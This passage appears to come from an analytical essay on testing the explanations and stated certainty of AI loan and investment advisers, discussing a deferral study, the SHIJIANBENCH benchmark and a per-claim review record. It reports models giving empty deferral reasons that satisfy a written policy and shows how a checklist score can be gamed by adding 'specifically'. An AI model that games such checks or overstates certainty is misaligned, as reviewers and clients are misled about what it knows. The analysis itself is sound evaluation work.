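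| | Written policy, normal files | Fixed rules, normal files | Written policy, missing information | Fixed rules, missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty deferrals | 27.3% | 7.4% | 45.3% | 8.8% |
| Average informativeness | 0.298 | 0.766 | 0.287 | 0.852 |
| Correct decisions | 42.2% | 90.9% | 33.1% | 38.8% |

Under the fixed rules, accuracy collapsed when information was missing, but the deferrals became more informative. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González call this a decoupling of governance from task performance and conclude that a bank has to measure each separately.

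#### How much of the result is built in

The software wrote its own deferrals from templates, stating the figure and cut-off that triggered each one. The researchers gave every template a perfect score without applying the checklist. When information is missing, more files fall below the completeness cut-offs, so the software writes more deferrals and the average score rises. The result shows that templates are informative by this standard, not that the model explained itself better.

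The study's design also causes part of the fall in accuracy, because the researchers fixed the correct answers before they removed information from the files. If a complete file supports approval, but the software defers the case because half the documents are now missing, the deferral counts as an error, although a careful reviewer would probably defer the case too.

The fixed rules don't seem to have improved the model's own writing. The study reports that about 41% of model-written deferrals were empty under these rules, which seems inconsistent with its other results. Templates score 1, so an average of 0.766 means that the model wrote at least 23% of the deferrals. Since only 7.4% of all deferrals were empty, at most 32% of the model-written ones could have been. Neither figure is good evidence of improvement on the 27.3% under the written policy.

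The fall in empty deferrals on normal files, from 27.3% to 7.4%, was also not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.162), because the model seldom deferred under the written policy. The 27.3% would fit 3 empty deferrals out of 11. Informativeness rose significantly in every condition, and the difference in empty deferrals was significant when information was missing.

The written-policy columns give a simpler comparison because they contain no templates. When information was missing, accuracy fell by nine points, while the average informativeness of the model's deferrals stayed poor, at about 0.29. This supports measuring accuracy and informativeness separately, though the evidence comes from few deferrals, one older model and invented cases. The study also did not directly measure overstatement. It scored only deferrals, and the model could name all the right details in a deferral while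 exaggerating what they prove.

A model can become much more accurate and still state uninformative confidence, as Damani and colleagues showed by training on right answers alone. A firm might still prefer to spend its money on a more accurate model and expect better explanations to follow, and on normal files both did improve together. But better accuracy can reduce the number of overstated claims without helping readers identify the ones that remain.

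### Certainty as a pass-or-fail test

The simplest way to supervise certainty is to ban some claims outright. *SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a ban in its test of investment advisers. Simulated investors consulted each adviser while trading Chinese mutual funds at historical prices from 2021 to 2026. The researchers adjusted the simulation to match the overall behaviour of 7,199 real investors, and compared each simulated investor's results with and without the adviser.

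GPT-4o then read every consultation and looked for violations. Promises such as "guaranteed profit", "will definitely recover" and "no risk" are one type. The others are pushing unsuitable risks, inventing facts, manipulative selling, and asking for passwords or bypassing safety checks. A single violation in any consultation reduces the adviser's total score to zero. Otherwise the total is:

total = 0.7 × investment results + 0.2 × business value + 0.1 × message quality

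Investment results combine higher returns with smaller losses from peak to trough. Business value covers whether investors followed the advice, were satisfied, stayed and deposited more money. Message quality combines accuracy and fit to the investor. All eight advisers passed the compliance test:

| Adviser | Total | Message quality | Investment results | Business value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 64.1 | 50.2 |
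| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.7 | 76.7 | 64.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 68.2 | 64.1 | 50.4 |
| Personalized rules | 61.1 | 56.3 | 64.9 | 50.3 |
| Fin-R1 (finance) | 56.4 | 51.0 | 58.7 | 51.1 |
| FinGPT-MT (finance) | 55.6 | 41.7 | 58.9 | 50.8 |
| General prudent rules | 54.1 | 20.8 | 60.5 | 48.4 |
| Neutral information | 54.0 | 15.4 | 61.0 | 48.7 |

Because every adviser passed, the test didn't help to choose between them, but it may still be worth having as a minimum standard. Scoring advisers on business value rewards those whose clients follow their advice. A confident tone can persuade clients to do so, so the scoring system needs a way to keep false promises from raising an adviser's score.

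The test catches only the most extreme overstatement. Saying a fund "will definitely recover" fails, but "very likely to recover" could pass even if such funds recover half the time, because the judge checks for forbidden promises and doesn't compare the wording with a success rate. "Bonds will protect your savings" might pass or fail depending on how the judge interprets it. GPT-4o's compliance ratings agreed well with those of human experts (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the experts agreed more closely with each other (0.98).

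If a single violation means failure, the result also depends on how many consultations the test includes. An adviser that makes a forbidden promise in one in a thousand consultations has a 10% chance of failing over 100 consultations and a 63% chance over 1,000. A firm would learn more from the violation rate than from a pass or fail.

The scores add some evidence that measuring results can't replace checking what an adviser writes. Neutral information scored lowest on message quality, yet investors who received it did better than those advised by either finance model. The investors were simulated, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how real clients would fare.

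### Objections to separate checks

#### Boilerplate hedges

A firm that expects to be checked for overstatement might add "may" to every sentence of its explanations. It would pass the check, but its clients would be no better informed.

Suppose an assistant makes 200 claims that the firm can later verify. Half are well established, and 95 of those 100 turn out right. The other half are doubtful, and 60 turn out right. A client can tell the two groups apart if the assistant writes "will" for the first and "may" for the second, but not if it writes "may" for both. A check that reports only overstatement rates using "may" throughout at least as highly as using both words. A check that reports the share of claims that were right for each word shows that the assistant didn't separate the groups, because the only entry is "may", with 155 right out of 200.

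This answers the objection when claims have outcomes to check them against. For long-term advice, a reviewer would have to judge whether each hedge is in the right place, and reviewers may disagree.

#### Scores that models can satisfy without informing anyone

De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, to explain why a model can satisfy a written policy with empty reasons. The law also applies to their own checklist, which adds 0.10 to a text's specificity score if the text contains "specifically" or "in particular". Adding "specifically" to the vague deferral about complexity would raise its score from 0.25 to 0.35, so it would no longer count as empty, even though the reviewer would learn nothing more.

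Firms can make the checklist harder to game by keeping it out of the model's instructions and training, and by having people read a sample of deferrals. A better test is to give a reviewer the deferral and see whether she requests the right document. This measures whether the deferral is useful to her, and adding the word "specifically" won't help her find a missing bank statement. Using reviewers costs far more than running a program, so a firm might run the program on every case and use reviewers on a few hundred, checking whether the program's scores rise without an improvement in reviewers' performance.

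#### Trust without understanding

A more serious worry is that explanations may do harm even when their content passes every check. Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023), in *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, tested this in France with Robex, a simplified robo-adviser for life insurance plans. European law requires providers to explain such recommendations by reference to the client's characteristics. Compared with no explanation, explanations of that kind did not improve people's understanding or their ability to follow good recommendations and reject bad ones. The more conversational, text-based version increased trust, sometimes to the user's detriment.

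On this evidence, a firm might do better to shorten its explanations than to supervise them. Jonaityte (2026) points out in *Transparency Features in Robo-Advice* that features meant to provide transparency can help or harm ordinary investors, although debates about policy and design often assume that more transparency helps. In the credit experiment, too, the explanation that left out how the algorithm weighed its data led to the best judgments overall.

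But this objection applies to requiring longer explanations, not to testing the ones a firm uses. Robex's recommendations would be just as accurate without the text beside them, so only a test of the explanations could show that the text was causing misplaced trust. If a short list of facts works better than a fluent paragraph, the firm would learn that from the same test and could use the list.

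More than 90% of participants in every group of the credit experiment called the information helpful, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the problem. A comprehension quiz could have misled the firm, because people who saw how the algorithm weighed its factors were 16 to 18 points more likely to name the most important one, yet less likely to notice when the algorithm gave it too much weight. Belton and colleagues recommend measuring what people decide. For a firm, that means showing test readers some explanations attached to bad recommendations and counting how many they reject.

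### A record for one recommendation

The assumption that a test can work is therefore reasonable for specific claims and for readers' decisions, but weak for a single overall quality score. A usable record would keep these parts separate. For the retirement client's recommendation, it would start with the action (move part of her savings from shares into bonds), the client data behind it, and the versions of the model and its instructions. It would then list each claim in the explanation:

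| Claim | How sure it sounds | Grounds | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| You retire in two years | Certain | Client's file | Supported |
| You would have little time to recover from a fall in shares | Certain | Retirement date and planned withdrawals | Supported |
| Bonds will protect your savings | Certain | Bonds often fall less than shares but lose value when interest rates rise | Overstated |

The reviewer would leave the action unchanged and change the last claim to "should reduce your losses if shares fall, but bonds can lose value too". The record would include both versions so the firm could count how often its assistant makes the same mistake.

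A claim about causes needs a separate entry. If the explanation is that the client's retirement date led to the recommendation, the firm can rerun the case with retirement twenty years away. If the recommendation stays the same, the date probably wasn't the reason. Running the original case ten more times would show how much the recommendation depends on chance, and running it once with her risk tolerance one level higher would show how much it depends on that single answer.

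*On the Explainability of Financial Robo-Advice Systems* investigates a process for checking explanations against MiFID II and other EU rules. The record should also include the result of such a legal review, but this can't replace the list of claims, because a suitability statement can cover every required topic and still overstate certainty with a phrase like "will protect".

Some entries would come from tests on many similar explanations, because one client's reaction proves little. These entries would include the share of test readers who thought a 10% loss was impossible, and the share who rejected the recommendation when the firm deliberately attached the same style of explanation to an unsuitable product.

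The last entry is a date for reviewing the outcome, with a space for the result. If the bonds have held their value by that date, the firm records the action as a success, but the original sentence stays marked as overstated.
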